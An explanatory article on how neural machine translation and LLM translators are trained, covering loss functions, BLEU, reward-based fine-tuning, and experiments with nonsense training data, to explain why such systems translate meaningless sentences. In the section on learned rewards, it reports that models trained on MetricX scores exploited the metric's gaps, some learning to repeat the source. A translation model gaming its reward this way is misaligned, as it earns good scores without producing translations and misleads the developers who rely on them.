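# Why neural machine translation systems translate meaningless sentences, and what this shows about their training

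## Kinds of meaningless input and how a neural translation system works

Neural machine translation (NMT) uses one neural network trained on pairs of source sentences and human translations. Google began moving its public translation service to this method in 2016. NMT systems return output for almost anything a user types, including meaningless text, which can be meaningless in quite different ways.

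An absurd sentence, such as "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously", has correct grammar and real words but makes no ordinary sense. Invented-word text, such as "Twas brillig, and the slithy toves" from Lewis Carroll's poem "Jabberwocky" (1871), combines normal grammar and function words with content words that the writer made up. A non-language string, such as "ba ba ba ba ba ba ba ba ba ba ba ba ba ba ba ba ba ba ba ba", contains no words and forms no sentence.

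A competent human translator would handle each of these inputs differently. The absurd sentence should be translated into an equally absurd one. "D'incolores idées vertes dorment furieusement" is an accurate French translation, and making it sensible would be a mistake. Carroll's line requires the translator to invent words. Frank Warrin's 1931 French version begins "Il brilgue: les tôves lubricilleux", which keeps the plural noun and its adjective but uses new words that sound French and give a similar hint of slime. Twenty repeats of "ba" have no meaning to translate, although copying them might be enough if they belong to a song. Otherwise, the translator would ask the client whether the file is damaged, or send it back. Abstention means declining to translate or pointing out that the input makes no sense.

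The same behaviour from a machine can therefore be right for one input and wrong for another. Translating word for word works for Chomsky's absurd sentence but not for Carroll's "slithy", where inventing a word is appropriate. Invented words would ruin a translation of Chomsky's sentence. A fluent, sensible French sentence is a mistranslation of any of these inputs, though it may look like the best output to someone who cannot read the source.

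The absurd sentence comes from the linguist Noam Chomsky's *Syntactic Structures* (1957), which sets it beside the same words in reverse, "Furiously sleep ideas green colorless". Neither version has a sensible meaning, but only the first is grammatical, and Konvička's *Colorless green ideas and the others* presents the pair as a demonstration that grammar is independent of meaning. Chomsky also concluded that being grammatical is different from being probable. Presumably nobody had ever uttered either sentence, so a statistical model based on past occurrence would put both equally far from English and miss a difference that any speaker notices. This argument holds against models that only count the word sequences in their data. A model that generalises across words can rate the grammatical version higher, because adjectives so often come before nouns in English text, and the networks in NMT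 systems generalise in this way.

Linguists had long made such sentences. Konvička describes how the French linguist Lucien Tesnière took "Le signal vert indique la voie libre" ("The green signal indicates right of way") and replaced each content word with the next word of the same part of speech in the dictionary. The result was "Le silence vertébral indispose la voile licite" ("The vertebral silence indisposes the licit sail"). The Russian linguist Lev Shcherba instead made up every content word in his sentence about a "glokaya kuzdra", but kept real endings. The suffixes mark "kuzdra" as a feminine noun, "glokaya" as the adjective that agrees with it, and a later word, "budlanula", as a past-tense verb. English relies more on word order to show how words are related. In both languages, a reader can tell who did something to whom without knowing what was done. A translator can preserve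 this structure in another language, but the string of syllables has no such structure to preserve.

### One sentence through an encoder-decoder

In the classic NMT system, an encoder turns the source sentence into vectors (lists of numbers) and a decoder writes the translation piece by piece. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, illustrate this with "The green witch arrived", which in Spanish is "Llegó la bruja verde". The Spanish verb comes first and the adjective follows its noun, so translating one word at a time from left to right would put the words in the wrong order.

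The system learns from a parallel corpus, a collection of sentences paired with their translations. Some corpora come from institutions, such as the United Nations corpus, which has on the order of 10 million sentences in six languages, and Europarl, which draws on the proceedings of the European Parliament. Others come from film subtitles or the web. ParaCrawl, a web corpus, has 223 million sentence pairs between English and 23 other EU languages. Training adjusts the network so that it gives a higher probability to the wording the human translator chose.

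The system first splits the sentence into tokens, which are words or pieces of words (subwords) from a vocabulary fixed in advance. For one common splitting method, Jurafsky and Martin give a usual vocabulary size of 8,000 to 32,000 tokens. Frequent words tend to stay whole, while rarer ones are broken up. Google's 2016 system, for example, split "Jet makers feud" into "J", "et", "makers", "fe" and "ud". The vocabulary also includes single characters, so the system can almost always spell out a new word. It splits "slithy" into a few familiar pieces, as it would an unusual surname, and nothing at this stage marks the word as invented. The system uses a special "unknown" token only for characters missing from the vocabulary.

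**Encoding.** The encoder turns the tokens *x* into a set of vectors, *h* = encoder(*x*), one per token. It uses attention, a calculation that mixes a weighted share of the other tokens' vectors into each token's vector. Attention in the encoder works in both directions, so the vector for "green" can reflect the "witch" that comes after it.

**Attention to the source.** The decoder then produces one token at a time:

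*y*ₜ₊₁ = decoder(*h*, *y*₁, …, *y*ₜ)

Each new token depends on the encoded source and on the translation so far. The link to the source is a layer called cross-attention:

CrossAttention(*Q*, *K*, *V*) = softmax(*QK*ᵀ / √*d*ₖ) *V*

Here *Q* (the queries) comes from the decoder's current state, while *K* and *V* (the keys and values) come from the encoder's vectors. The layer compares the query with the key of every source token and divides the results by √*d*ₖ, where *d*ₖ is the number of dimensions in each key, to keep them in a manageable range. The softmax function turns them into positive weights that add up to one, and the layer uses these weights to average the values. Much of the weight would probably fall on "arrived" for the first Spanish word and on "green" for "verde". Because the weights add up to one whatever the source contains, the layer still returns an average of the values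 when the source is twenty "ba"s.

**Choosing the next token.** From this the decoder computes a probability for every token in the vocabulary. These probabilities also add up to one, so some token always ranks highest, even if they are all nearly equal. Taking the most probable token at each step can miss the most probable sequence. Jurafsky and Martin give a toy case in which "yes" leads "ok" at the first step, 0.5 to 0.4, but the best continuation after "yes" has a probability of 0.4 and the best one after "ok" has 0.7. "Ok ok" is therefore more probable than "yes yes", 0.28 to 0.20. Most systems use beam search, which keeps several partial translations (usually between five and ten), extends each of them, and drops all but the best at every step. A candidate's score is the sum of the logarithms of its token probabilities, often divided by its length because the sum alone favors short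 outputs.

**Stopping.** After "Llegó la bruja verde", the most probable next token should be the end-of-sentence token, which closes the translation. The decoder predicts this token like any other in its vocabulary. The basic design has no check that the output covers every source word or that it hasn't gone on too long. It also has no token for "this makes no sense". To abstain, the system would have to write such a remark in Spanish in place of the translation, and translators seldom leave such remarks in a parallel corpus.

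Jurafsky and Martin describe the decoder as "essentially a conditional language model". A language model predicts the next token from the text before it. After "la bruja", some Spanish continuations are likelier than others, even without considering the source sentence, "The green witch arrived". This expectation, based only on the translation so far, is the target-side prior. The prior and the source mostly favor the same words when the input is an ordinary sentence, but a string of syllables provides little information, while the prior still makes some continuations likelier than others.

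### Fluency, adequacy and BLEU

People who evaluate translations distinguish fluency, which is whether the output reads as good language, from adequacy, which is whether it has the same meaning as the source. Raters may score each on a scale of 1 to 5 or 1 to 100. Jurafsky and Martin note that raters without translation experience find it hard to keep the two apart and need training.

When the input is meaningless, adequacy and fluency diverge. An adequate translation of "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" has to be strange, and a rater who sees only the French may well mark it down as unnatural. For "Jabberwocky", adequacy is partly a matter of taste, though a rater can still check the grammatical relations. Adequacy hardly applies to twenty "ba"s. The output can still be fluent, but the more it reads like a real sentence, the less it has to do with the input.

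Human rating is slow and expensive, so researchers often use automatic scores, and much of the NMT literature reports BLEU. It measures the overlap between a system's output and a human reference translation, on a scale from 0 to 100. The calculation takes the share of the output's single words that also occur in the reference, then the same share for runs of two, three and four words, and combines them:

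BLEU = 100 × *B* × (*p*₁ *p*₂ *p*₃ *p*₄)^¼

The *p*s are those four shares, and *B* is a penalty for output that is too short. Suppose the reference is "witness for the past" and the system produces "witness of the past". Three of its four words and one of its three word pairs ("the past") match, but no run of three words does, so this reasonable translation gets a plain score of zero. This is one reason researchers compute BLEU over a whole test set rather than sentence by sentence.

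BLEU does not distinguish fluency from adequacy, and it requires a reference translation. Someone can write one for an absurd sentence. Carroll's poem could have hundreds, all with different made-up words, and a good new version would share few of those words. The syllables have no obvious reference except a refusal to translate. Jurafsky and Martin also warn that overlap scores such as BLEU are poor at comparing very different kinds of system, and two very different kinds of translation system are now in daily use.

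### Translation in 2026

Jurafsky and Martin, in a draft dated January 2026, still call the encoder-decoder the standard architecture for machine translation. In competitions, it has largely been replaced by large language models (LLMs), general-purpose text generators such as Google's Gemini that translate when asked. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) evaluates 60 systems in the general translation contest at WMT, the field's yearly conference. Participants submitted 36 of them and the organisers added 24. The systems the organisers added, listed with the preliminary rankings (Koehn, Lakougna and colleagues, 2025), were nearly all LLMs. The exceptions were NLLB-200, Meta's encoder-decoder for 200 languages, and three online services under masked names. Wu, Troshin and colleagues (2026), in *UvA-MT's Participation in the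 WMT26 General Translation Shared Task*, used LLMs for all 23 translation directions. They prompted a model to refine its own translations, then had LLMs compare the resulting candidates in pairs and vote for a winner.

Public services have changed over less completely, at least at Google. In December 2025, *Bringing state-of-the-art Gemini translation capabilities to Google Translate* (Yao, 2025) announced Gemini-based text translation for users in the United States and India, between English and nearly 20 languages. It promoted the new version's handling of idioms, such as translating "stole my thunder" into Spanish by its meaning rather than word for word. 9to5Google's *Google Translate adding model picker for ‘Advanced’ or ‘Fast’ translations* describes a menu in which "Advanced" is the default but works only for select languages. In September 2026, text translation outside those two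 countries still ran on the "classic" system, according to *日本！Gemini統合「Google 翻訳」展開拡大【Android】* (石井, 2026), a post on a Japanese technology blog. The Android app in Japan had just begun to offer a switch between the two systems, but there was no sign of it yet on the web or on iPhones.

Live speech translation in Google Translate is further along, and began moving to a newer model, Gemini 4 Live Translate, on December 2, 2026, according to GeekRadar's *Google Translate starts speaking sooner* (2026). For business customers, Google Cloud's *Google translation offerings* lists a standard NMT model and a "Translation LLM", with only the NMT model in the basic tier. A line of "Jabberwocky" typed into Google Translate in late 2026 may therefore pass through either kind of system, depending on the country, the language pair, the device and a menu setting, and a screenshot of a funny result is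 hard to interpret without those details.

The two kinds differ most in what they learn from. A dedicated encoder-decoder typically starts from random weights and trains on sentence pairs, some of which may be synthetic. An LLM first learns to predict the next token in a very large body of general text, most of which is unrelated to translation. Its developers then train it further on instructions with good answers, and sometimes on translation in particular. Google built the models in *TranslateGemma*, for instance, by further training the general model Gemma 3 on data that included nearly 500 language pairs beyond the core set. Most LLMs also have no separate encoder. The request, the source sentence and the translation form one sequence, which a single network continues by predicting each next token.

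Both kinds of system learn by predicting the next token, but their training text differs in what follows a sentence. In a parallel corpus, the source sentence is followed by a translation and hardly ever by a comment on it. General text includes Carroll's poem along with essays about it, decades of argument over Chomsky's sentence, and many people answering gibberish with "what?". An LLM given twenty "ba"s can therefore plausibly continue with a question, a remark or a translation. Which it produces will depend on its later training and the prompt, and a translation service has an obvious reason to tell the model to return only the translation.

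## What the training loss pays for

Training adjusts a translation system's weights to reduce a single number, the cross-entropy loss. For each token of the human translation, the penalty is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to that token. Jean, Cho and colleagues (2014), in *On Using Very Large Target Vocabulary for Neural Machine Translation*, write the standard objective as a search for the weights that maximise the sum of these log-probabilities over the whole corpus. With the sign flipped, so that lower is better, the loss is

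*L* = − Σₙ Σₜ log *p*(*y*ₜ | *y*₁, …, *y*ₜ₋₁, *x*)

The first sum runs over the sentence pairs and the second over the tokens of each translation. The source sentence is *x*. The earlier tokens *y*₁, …, *y*ₜ₋₁ come from the human translation, even where the model would have predicted different ones.

Take "The witch sleeps" with the human translation "La bruja duerme", and count each word as one token. Suppose the model gives "La" a probability of 0.8, then "bruja" 0.9, then "duerme" 0.7. The loss for this pair is

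−ln 0.8 − ln 0.9 − ln 0.7 = 0.223 + 0.105 + 0.357 = 0.685 nats

A nat is the unit of information for natural logarithms, equal to about 1.44 bits. A probability of 1 would add nothing to the loss, and a probability of 0.01 would add 4.6 nats. A real system would add a fourth term for the end-of-sentence token.

For the pair "The idea sleeps" and "La idea duerme", the loss is again 0.685 nats if the model gives the three Spanish words the same probabilities as before. The loss depends only on those probabilities, not on whether an idea can sleep. An actual model would probably start by giving "duerme" a lower probability after "La idea", because Spanish writers seldom put those words together, so the absurd pair would have a higher loss than the sensible one. Training would then raise the probability of "duerme" when the source has "sleeps". An absurd sentence with an accurate translation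 therefore trains the model to follow the source even when the resulting Spanish is unlikely.

### The lowest possible loss

Over a large corpus, the average loss per sentence pair approaches an expected value, which splits into two parts. Let *p*(*y* | *x*) be how often human translators would produce the translation *y* for the source *x*, and let *q*(*y* | *x*) be the model's probability for it. Adding and subtracting log *p*(*y* | *x*) inside the average gives

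E[−log *q*(*y* | *x*)] = E[−log *p*(*y* | *x*)] + E[log (*p*(*y* | *x*) / *q*(*y* | *x*))]

The first term on the right is the conditional entropy of translations given sources, written *H*(*Y* | *X*). It measures how much translators vary when they have the same sentence in front of them. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the true distribution and the model's, averaged over sources. KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions match. So

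expected loss = *H*(*Y* | *X*) + average over *x* of KL(*p* ‖ *q*)

*Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (Majumdar, 2026) gives the same identity for generative models in general, where the entropy is a floor on the loss that no amount of data or computing power can lower.

Suppose that seven in ten translators write "La bruja duerme" and the other three write "La bruja está durmiendo". The best possible model assigns these translations probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, and its average loss is 0.611 nats. A model that assigns each a probability of 0.5 has an average loss of 0.693 nats. The difference of 0.082 nats is the KL divergence between the translators' distribution and the model's. Encoder-decoders behave roughly as if their loss has a minimum like this. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Machine Translation*, Ghorbani, Firat and colleagues (2021) trained models of many sizes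 on about 2.2 billion English–German sentence pairs, and a curve that falls towards a constant fitted the losses closely.

The training loss averages over source sentences in proportion to how often they occur in the training data, so an input that never occurs there adds nothing to the loss. Two models that agree on every sentence in the corpus would have the same loss, even if one copies a string of twenty "ba"s and the other turns it into a sentence about fisheries policy. Which of these happens depends on how the network generalises. Web corpora do contain some junk, but what a model learns from it depends on the text it was paired with.

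The loss doesn't include the probability of the source either, only the probability of the translation given the source. A dedicated encoder-decoder therefore never has to learn whether its input is an ordinary sentence. An LLM does learn some estimate of how likely any sentence is from its training on general text. But when developers fine-tune it on translations, the usual loss again covers only the translation. *Better Literary Translation* (2026), for instance, uses the negative average log-probability of the best available translation given the source. Nothing in that formula trains the model to respond differently when the source is improbable.

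The best model declines to translate as often as the translators did for similar input. If a corpus contained many meaningless strings of syllables, and translators had written "[illegible]" beside 60% of them, the best model would write "[illegible]" with a probability of 0.6 for a string of that kind. Without such pairs, it would give "[illegible]" a low probability.

Developers also clean their data in ways that probably make such pairs rarer. According to Tencent's *Hunyuan-MT Technical Report* (2025), the company used a language model to discard single-language documents with high perplexity, meaning text that is very hard for the model to predict. It kept only sentence pairs that an automatic estimator rated as good translations. The first filter should remove most gibberish, and the second should remove most pairs that have a remark in place of a translation. Tencent then prompts its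 model to translate "without additional explanation", and the prompt in Google's *TranslateGemma Technical Report* (2026) also rules out commentary.

### What the source adds to the prior

The log-probability of each token also splits in two:

log *p*(*y*ₜ | *y*₁, …, *y*ₜ₋₁, *x*) = log *p*(*y*ₜ | *y*₁, …, *y*ₜ₋₁) + log [*p*(*y*ₜ | *y*₁, …, *y*ₜ₋₁, *x*) / *p*(*y*ₜ | *y*₁, …, *y*ₜ₋₁)]

The first term is the target-side prior, and the second is what the source adds to it. Suppose that after "La bruja" the prior alone gives "duerme" a probability of 0.01, for a loss of 4.605 nats. If "sleeps" in the source raises the probability to 0.7, it adds ln 70, or 4.248 nats, to the log probability, and the loss falls to 0.357 nats, as in the first example.

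Bugliarello, Mielke and colleagues (2020), in *It's Easier to Translate out of English than into it*, measured this split on Europarl, the European Parliament corpus. They trained models to translate 20 languages into English, using the same 190,733 sentences each time, and trained a decoder on the English side alone. The average loss on an English test sentence was 154.2 bits without a source and 57.3 bits with one, so the source reduced the loss by 96.9 bits, or 63%. Romanian sources reduced it the most (106.1 bits) and Dutch the least (86.5). The remaining 57.3 bits combine the translators' free choices with the models' shortcomings.

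If a model learned only to write good English, its loss would stop falling at about 154 bits. To reduce it further, the model has to learn how words or phrases in the source regularly correspond to those in the translation.

If the corpus is shuffled so that each source sentence is paired with a random sentence of the target language, the source carries no information about its partner, and *p*(*y* | *x*) equals *p*(*y*). The fraction in the second term is then 1, and its logarithm is 0. By the identity above, the best model sets *q*(*y* | *x*) equal to *p*(*y*), so it writes plausible sentences and ignores the source. If the source did affect its predictions, the KL divergence would be positive and the model would do worse on new pairs. A large enough network could still memorise a finite shuffled corpus, but this would lower its loss only on those pairs. Researchers have trained systems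 on mismatched text to test how far this holds in practice.

Replacing every English word in the corpus with its own made-up spelling, used consistently, would by contrast leave the loss unchanged. For a system that treats each word as one token and starts from random weights, this only renumbers the vocabulary. The floor *H*(*Y* | *X*) is the same, and so is everything the system can learn, although an English speaker could no longer read the source side. Subwords complicate this a little, because related words would no longer share pieces. The loss depends on the correspondence between source and target sentences, and meaning affects it only where it helps predict which words the translator chose.

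### How much meaning is worth

How often that happens, and how much it saves, is easiest to see with invented numbers. Say that translators render the English word "bank" as "banco" (the institution) 90% of the time and as "orilla" (the side of a river) 10% of the time. A model that ignores the context can do no better than to predict those proportions, at an average cost of

0.9 × 0.105 + 0.1 × 2.303 = 0.325 nats

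for each "bank". A model that always knew the right sense would save all of it. For a single word this is a large saving, nearly half the loss of the whole three-word sentence above, so training has plenty of pressure to find clues.

Most of the clues to the right translation of "bank" are neighbouring words. "Loan" and "account" point to one translation, "muddy" and "fishing" to the other, and a model can learn these associations without knowing anything else about banks. In the remaining cases, the neighbouring words don't determine the translation and the translator relied on knowledge of the world, as in the ambiguous sentences that researchers use to test for understanding. Suppose that 1 token in 1,000 is of this kind, and that a model without the knowledge gives two translations equal probability. Knowing the right one then lowers the loss on that token by at most ln 2, or 0.693 nats,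 and the average loss over all tokens by at most about 0.0007 nats. The rate of 1 in 1,000 is an assumption, and the true rate will vary with the language pair and the kind of text.

A gain of this size would be too small to detect in ordinary measurements. Ghorbani's group estimated that the loss per token varies by chance between training runs with a standard deviation of about 0.003, four times the size of this gain. The gain would also barely change BLEU. Even much larger reductions in loss can fail to improve translation quality. On test sets where the source was the original text, Ghorbani and colleagues found that larger models kept lowering the loss after BLEU had stopped improving.

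The evidence is better for a related problem, the use of earlier sentences. German has three words for "it", and the choice depends on the gender of the noun that "it" refers to, which may be in the previous sentence. Fernandes, Yin and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring and Increasing Context Usage in Context-Aware Machine Translation*, give the example "The Church is merciful. It always welcomes the misguided lamb." The German word for church is feminine, so "it" should be "sie". A model that could see the previous sentence still wrote "es", as did a model that couldn't. The researchers measured the use of context by how much the loss dropped when the model received it. One previous sentence gave most of the benefit, and further ones added little. Their stronger, pretrained model made hardly any use of earlier source sentences.

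Lupo, Dinarelli and Besacier (2021), in *Divide and Rule*, attribute this kind of failure to sparsity. A model can translate most words correctly without using anything outside the sentence, so only a few words in the corpus train it to use context. More training data helps, but inefficiently. Lupo's group instead cut training sentences into segments, so that many more words depended on the segment before. Cutting in the middle separated the main verb from its subject or object in 18.1% of sentences. Fernandes and colleagues hid random words of the current source sentence during training, and their model then got the church's pronoun right. Both groups raised the share of tokens on which context lowers the loss, and the models learned to use context. World knowledge is a different kind of information from the previous sentence, but it too is useful on only a small share of tokens, so the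 same explanation applies.

The average gain is small because the occasions are rare. On each one, though, the model loses up to 0.693 nats, and training corrects it as it would for any other token. The corpus of Ghorbani and colleagues had about 55 billion tokens, so a rate of 1 in 1,000 would mean tens of millions of occasions. The difficulty is that they involve many different facts, each of which may come up only a few times.

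Whether a model learns such facts depends heavily on its size. Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, trained language models on ordinary web text mixed with invented biographies. When the share of biographies was fixed, recall stayed near zero in small models and then rose steeply beyond a certain size. A model with 410 million parameters (adjustable weights) recalled almost none of the facts when biographies made up 30% of the text, but about 80% of them when the share was 40%. A model with 70 million parameters recalled almost nothing at a 20% share, even after training on each biography around 3,000 times.

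Gu's group compares this to packing a knapsack. A model with limited capacity minimizes its total loss by storing whatever lowers the loss most per unit of capacity. In a small model, common patterns use all the capacity, while a larger model has room left for rarer facts. The group studied language models recalling biographies, so the thresholds don't carry over to translation, but the reasoning should. It suggests that a small translation system could show no trace of some piece of world knowledge while a larger one, trained with the same loss on the same data, has it.

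Apart from their size, LLMs have the advantage of being trained to predict general text, which rewards world knowledge on many more tokens than translation does. In translation, the source usually states the relevant fact already. A model can translate "Paris is the capital of France" without having learned that it is true, but it needs to have learned the fact to continue "The capital of France is" correctly. An LLM already has this knowledge when its translation training begins, so that training only has to teach it to use the knowledge.

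### Rewards for similar meaning

Researchers have long wanted a training signal closer to meaning than the probability of one translator's exact words. In *Beyond BLEU* (2019), Wieting, Berg-Kirkpatrick and colleagues built one from a measure of semantic similarity. A small model, trained on 16.77 million pairs of paraphrases, turns a sentence into the average of its subwords' vectors. The similarity of two sentences, SIM, is the cosine of the angle between their vectors. On its own, SIM led to long and repetitive translations, so the researchers multiplied it by a penalty for any difference in length between the output *h* and the reference *r*:

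SIMILE = LP^0.25 × SIM(*r*, *h*), where LP = exp(1 − longer length / shorter length)

They first trained each system with cross-entropy in the usual way. Then they applied minimum risk training, in which the model produces eight candidate translations of a source and each candidate *u* has a cost, here 1 − SIMILE. The quantity to reduce is the expected cost:

risk = Σᵤ cost(*u*) × *p*(*u* | *x*) / Σᵤ′ *p*(*u*′ | *x*)

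Training shifts probability towards the candidates with lower loss. The researchers kept cross-entropy as part of the loss, with a weight between 0.2 and 0.4, because SIM doesn't measure fluency well. For comparison, they ran the same procedure with BLEU as the reward. The corpora were small, with between about 208,000 and 284,000 sentence pairs each, and the target language was always English. Translators rated 200 outputs per language from 0 to 5 for how well each conveyed the reference.

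| Source language | BLEU: cross-entropy only | BLEU: BLEU reward | BLEU: SIMILE reward | Rating: cross-entropy only | Rating: BLEU reward | Rating: SIMILE reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 27.52 | 27.92 | 28.56 | 0.93 | 0.85 | 1.00 |
| Czech | 17.02 | 17.38 | 17.60 | 0.98 | 0.90 | 1.02 |
| Russian | 17.92 | 17.97 | 18.44 | 1.22 | 1.21 | 1.31 |
| Turkish | 14.47 | 15.10 | 15.47 | 0.98 | 1.03 | 0.78 |

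Training with the SIMILE reward gave the best BLEU scores in all four languages, better even than training on BLEU itself. One likely reason is that BLEU gives no partial credit. For the reference "Workers have begun to clean up in Röszke", BLEU scored "Workers are beginning to clean up workers" above "In Röszke, workers are beginning to clean up" (29 against 26), while SIM scored them 69 and 95. Human raters preferred the SIMILE systems except in Turkish, where repetition was a serious problem. But all the ratings were low. A score of 1 meant that the topic was the same but the meaning was different, so these were weak systems, and their ratings were at most a tenth of a point higher than with cross-entropy alone.

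Rewards of this general kind are now common in translation training, usually as a further stage after cross-entropy. In one family of methods, preference learning, developers collect pairs of translations in which one is better, and training raises the probability of the better one relative to the other. The preferences may come from people, but researchers also use automatic quality scores in their place, as *Cross-Preference Learning for Sentence-Level and Context-Aware Machine Translation* (2026) recounts.

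The other family is reinforcement learning, most often with a method called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The model samples several translations of the same source, a reward function scores them, and each translation gets an advantage:

advantage = (its reward − the group's mean reward) / the group's standard deviation

Training makes translations with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative one less likely. An added penalty usually keeps the model from drifting too far from where it started.

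*Reference-Free Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning for MT* (Garcia-Estrada, Escolano and Fonallosa, 2026) is the closest successor to the 2019 work. It applied GRPO to NLLB-200, Meta's encoder-decoder, with a reward that compares the output with the source and so needs no reference translation. Half of the reward was the similarity between source and output in a vector space shared by many languages. The other half came from COMET-Kiwi, a model trained on human ratings to estimate quality from the source and output alone. Translation from English improved in all 13 languages tested. On chrF++, which scores character and word overlap with a reference from 0 to 100, the gains ranged from 0.10 points for Arabic to 5.03 for Traditional Chinese, where the original system was weakest.

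Industrial systems combine several rewards. Tencent used a learned quality metric, an LLM as judge, a score for important terms and a penalty for repetition, and reports first place in 30 of 31 language pairs at WMT25. *TranslateGemma*'s rewards include two learned estimates of translation errors and an overlap score. These rewards and a round of cross-entropy training on translations reduced the largest model's average predicted error from 4.04 to 3.09, on a scale from 0 (best) to 25. The human ratings are more informative, because a version of the metric that predicted these errors had also served as a reward. Human raters scored the new model higher than plain Gemma 3 in seven of ten language pairs, about the same in both pairs with German as the target, and lower from Japanese to English, where it mistranslated more names.

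Reinforcement learning doesn't always give better results. *SalamandraTA at WMT 2026 Terminology Shared Task* (2026) compares a model trained on ordinary instructions with the same team's GRPO system from the previous year. The newer model used the right term 94.0% of the time, compared with 91.3% for the older one, though their training data also differed.

Learned rewards also have gaps, and training tends to exploit them. In *Mending the Holes*, Liu, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) tested MetricX, a widely used quality estimator whose scores they put on a scale from −25 to 0 (perfect). For an English sentence that needed a Chinese translation, MetricX gave −2.05 to a version with an invented extra clause, −2.36 to a translation into Korean and −3.08 to an English paraphrase. Some models trained on such scores ended up repeating the source. To make the reward depend on correspondence with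 the source again, they gave −25 to any output in the wrong language and added a large bonus for word alignment, which measures how many words in the source and the output have a match in the other text.

All of these rewards score a translation against a reference or against its source. If the source is "The idea sleeps", the output with the most similar meaning is "La idea duerme", and a more sensible sentence would score lower. *HOMURA* (2026) tests explicitly for preserved meaning. Its reward model translates the output back in its reasoning, and gives 1 only if the core information of the source has survived and the output is adequate and fluent. Google's *TranslateGemma* comes closest to judging the source. One of its rewards comes from an LLM judge that marks passages a native speaker wouldn't have written, unless they are unnatural because the source is. The judge has to detect a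 strange source to apply this exception, but it then accepts a strange translation. This is the right policy for Chomsky's sentence, but it doesn't help when the source is a string of syllables.

Simply adding a score for how meaningful the source is would not change what the model learns. Every candidate translation of the same source would receive the same bonus or penalty, so the group's mean would shift by the same amount, and GRPO would cancel the shift when it subtracts that mean. In minimum risk training, the candidates' weights add up to one, so the extra score would add a constant to the loss that no change to the model could reduce.

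To teach a model to abstain, a reward would have to rank a remark such as "this text makes no sense" above every translation of a meaningless source. Most current rewards would rank it lower, because it shares hardly any words with the source and translating it back doesn't recover the input. *CAT-Translate* (2026) notes that MetricX is fairly tolerant of added explanations, and treats this as a defect in a reward for a model that should return only the translation. The training set would also have to include meaningless sources. Liu's group trained on news text after filtering out low-quality sentences, and Garcia-Estrada and colleagues used news and a standard set of test sentences, so their models had few chances, if any, to try a refusal when it was the right answer.

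## Training on meaningless or mismatched text

If the training loss depends only on how source and target sentences correspond, a network should be able to learn something about translation from meaningless text. If it is trained on meaningful sentences paired at random, it should learn only to write the target language, because the source doesn't help it predict the target. Researchers have tried both kinds of training, though most had other aims, such as cleaning training data, improving chatbots or making a joke.

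### Nonsense words and random trees

In *Synthetic Pre-Training Tasks for Neural Machine Translation*, He, Blackwood and colleagues (2022) wanted models that had not picked up toxic or private text from the web. They pre-trained a standard encoder-decoder on 2 million artificial sentence pairs, then fine-tuned it on a smaller corpus of real translations. For comparison, they trained the same network from random weights on the real corpus alone.

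In one version, the researchers made the artificial pairs by replacing words in real German–English pairs with nonsense tokens. Each word had its own token, which stayed the same throughout, so "My second comment is rather more serious." became "UKVFB IJODB XRWOB SZEIA AHBNB LATAA MCSDA ETFJA". They varied the share of words replaced from 0 to 100%, pre-trained models on the resulting text, then fine-tuned them on other language pairs. At 75%, the models scored close to those pre-trained on the original text. Even at 100%, pre-training beat training from scratch for several pairs, including Indonesian–English and Burmese–English.

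The 75% result is less striking than it sounds because the replacement appears to apply to each occurrence of a word separately. A word that occurs 10,000 times in the corpus would still have its real spelling about 2,500 times. German and English words are also replaced independently. In one of the paper's examples, the German "zweite" is paired with the nonsense token for "second". Elsewhere it would be paired with "second" itself, so a model could learn the two forms as synonyms.

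At 100% no real words remain, but the corpus is less meaningless than it looks. He and colleagues point out that word frequencies, word order, grammatical dependencies and alignments all survive. So do the patterns of use from which a model could learn something about meaning. For example, the token for "loan" still appears near the token for "bank". Anyone with the two word lists could read the whole corpus. Full replacement therefore tests whether pre-training has to use real words, but not whether the text has to be meaningful.

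Only 112 of the 18,095 subwords in the Indonesian training text also appeared in the fully renamed German, and the renamed English shared none with the real English. Almost all the vectors that the model had learned for individual tokens were therefore useless for the real text, so the benefit must have come from the inner layers.

For a stricter test, the researchers made a corpus that contained no human language. The source vocabulary is all 17,576 three-letter lowercase strings, and the "translation" of each string is the same string in uppercase. They drew the words of each source sentence at random. They then split the sentence at a random point and kept splitting the parts the same way until only single words remained, which gives a binary tree. To produce the target, they swapped the two branches at each fork with a probability of 0.15. Suppose the source is "qne jda rnu kzl", and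 the tree has "jda rnu" as one branch of a fork and "kzl" as the other. If those two branches swap, the target is "QNE KZL JDA RNU". The pair "jda rnu" moves as a block, much as a phrase does in real translation.

In this corpus, no word helps predict its neighbours. Without the source sentence, a model's average loss per target word can't go below ln 17,576, or 9.77 nats. Once the source is given, the only uncertainty is which branches were swapped. Training on this text therefore rewards almost only matching target words to source words and reordering them.

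Two simpler tasks used random words without the trees, and the target was either an exact copy of the source or the same sequence in uppercase. The last kind of artificial text used real words. The researchers extracted matching phrases from the small real corpus and strung them together at random. The words and their order are correct within each phrase, but the resulting sentences are mostly gibberish.

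The table gives the scores after fine-tuning, in spBLEU, which is BLEU computed on subwords. All translations are into English.

| Pre-training | Burmese (Myanmar) | Indonesian | Turkish |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (from scratch) | 4.1 | 18.2 | 14.7 |
| Copying | 3.2 | 16.8 | 12.4 |
| Lowercase to uppercase | 6.7 | 21.8 | 13.4 |
| Reordered trees | 11.4 | 23.1 | 14.4 |
| Random real phrases | 14.0 | 27.3 | 16.5 |
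| *Real pairs for fine-tuning* | *18,000* | *about 22,000* | *207,700* |

Copying made every score worse. Mapping one set of symbols to another helped with the two small corpora, and adding the trees helped more, especially for Burmese. The tree data produced about three quarters of the gain that real phrases did for Burmese, and just over half for Indonesian. Since the trees contain no information about any language, this is good evidence that some of what a translation model learns is independent of meaning.

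How much this training helps is harder to say. On FLORES, a separate benchmark, the trees raised Indonesian–English from 7.2 to 12.2 but Burmese–English only from 1.8 to 2.5, and both Burmese scores are too low for a usable system. Adding more tree data barely helped, whereas scores with the phrases kept rising until about a million artificial pairs. He and colleagues conclude that the tree data prepares the network for translation without teaching it any real word matches.

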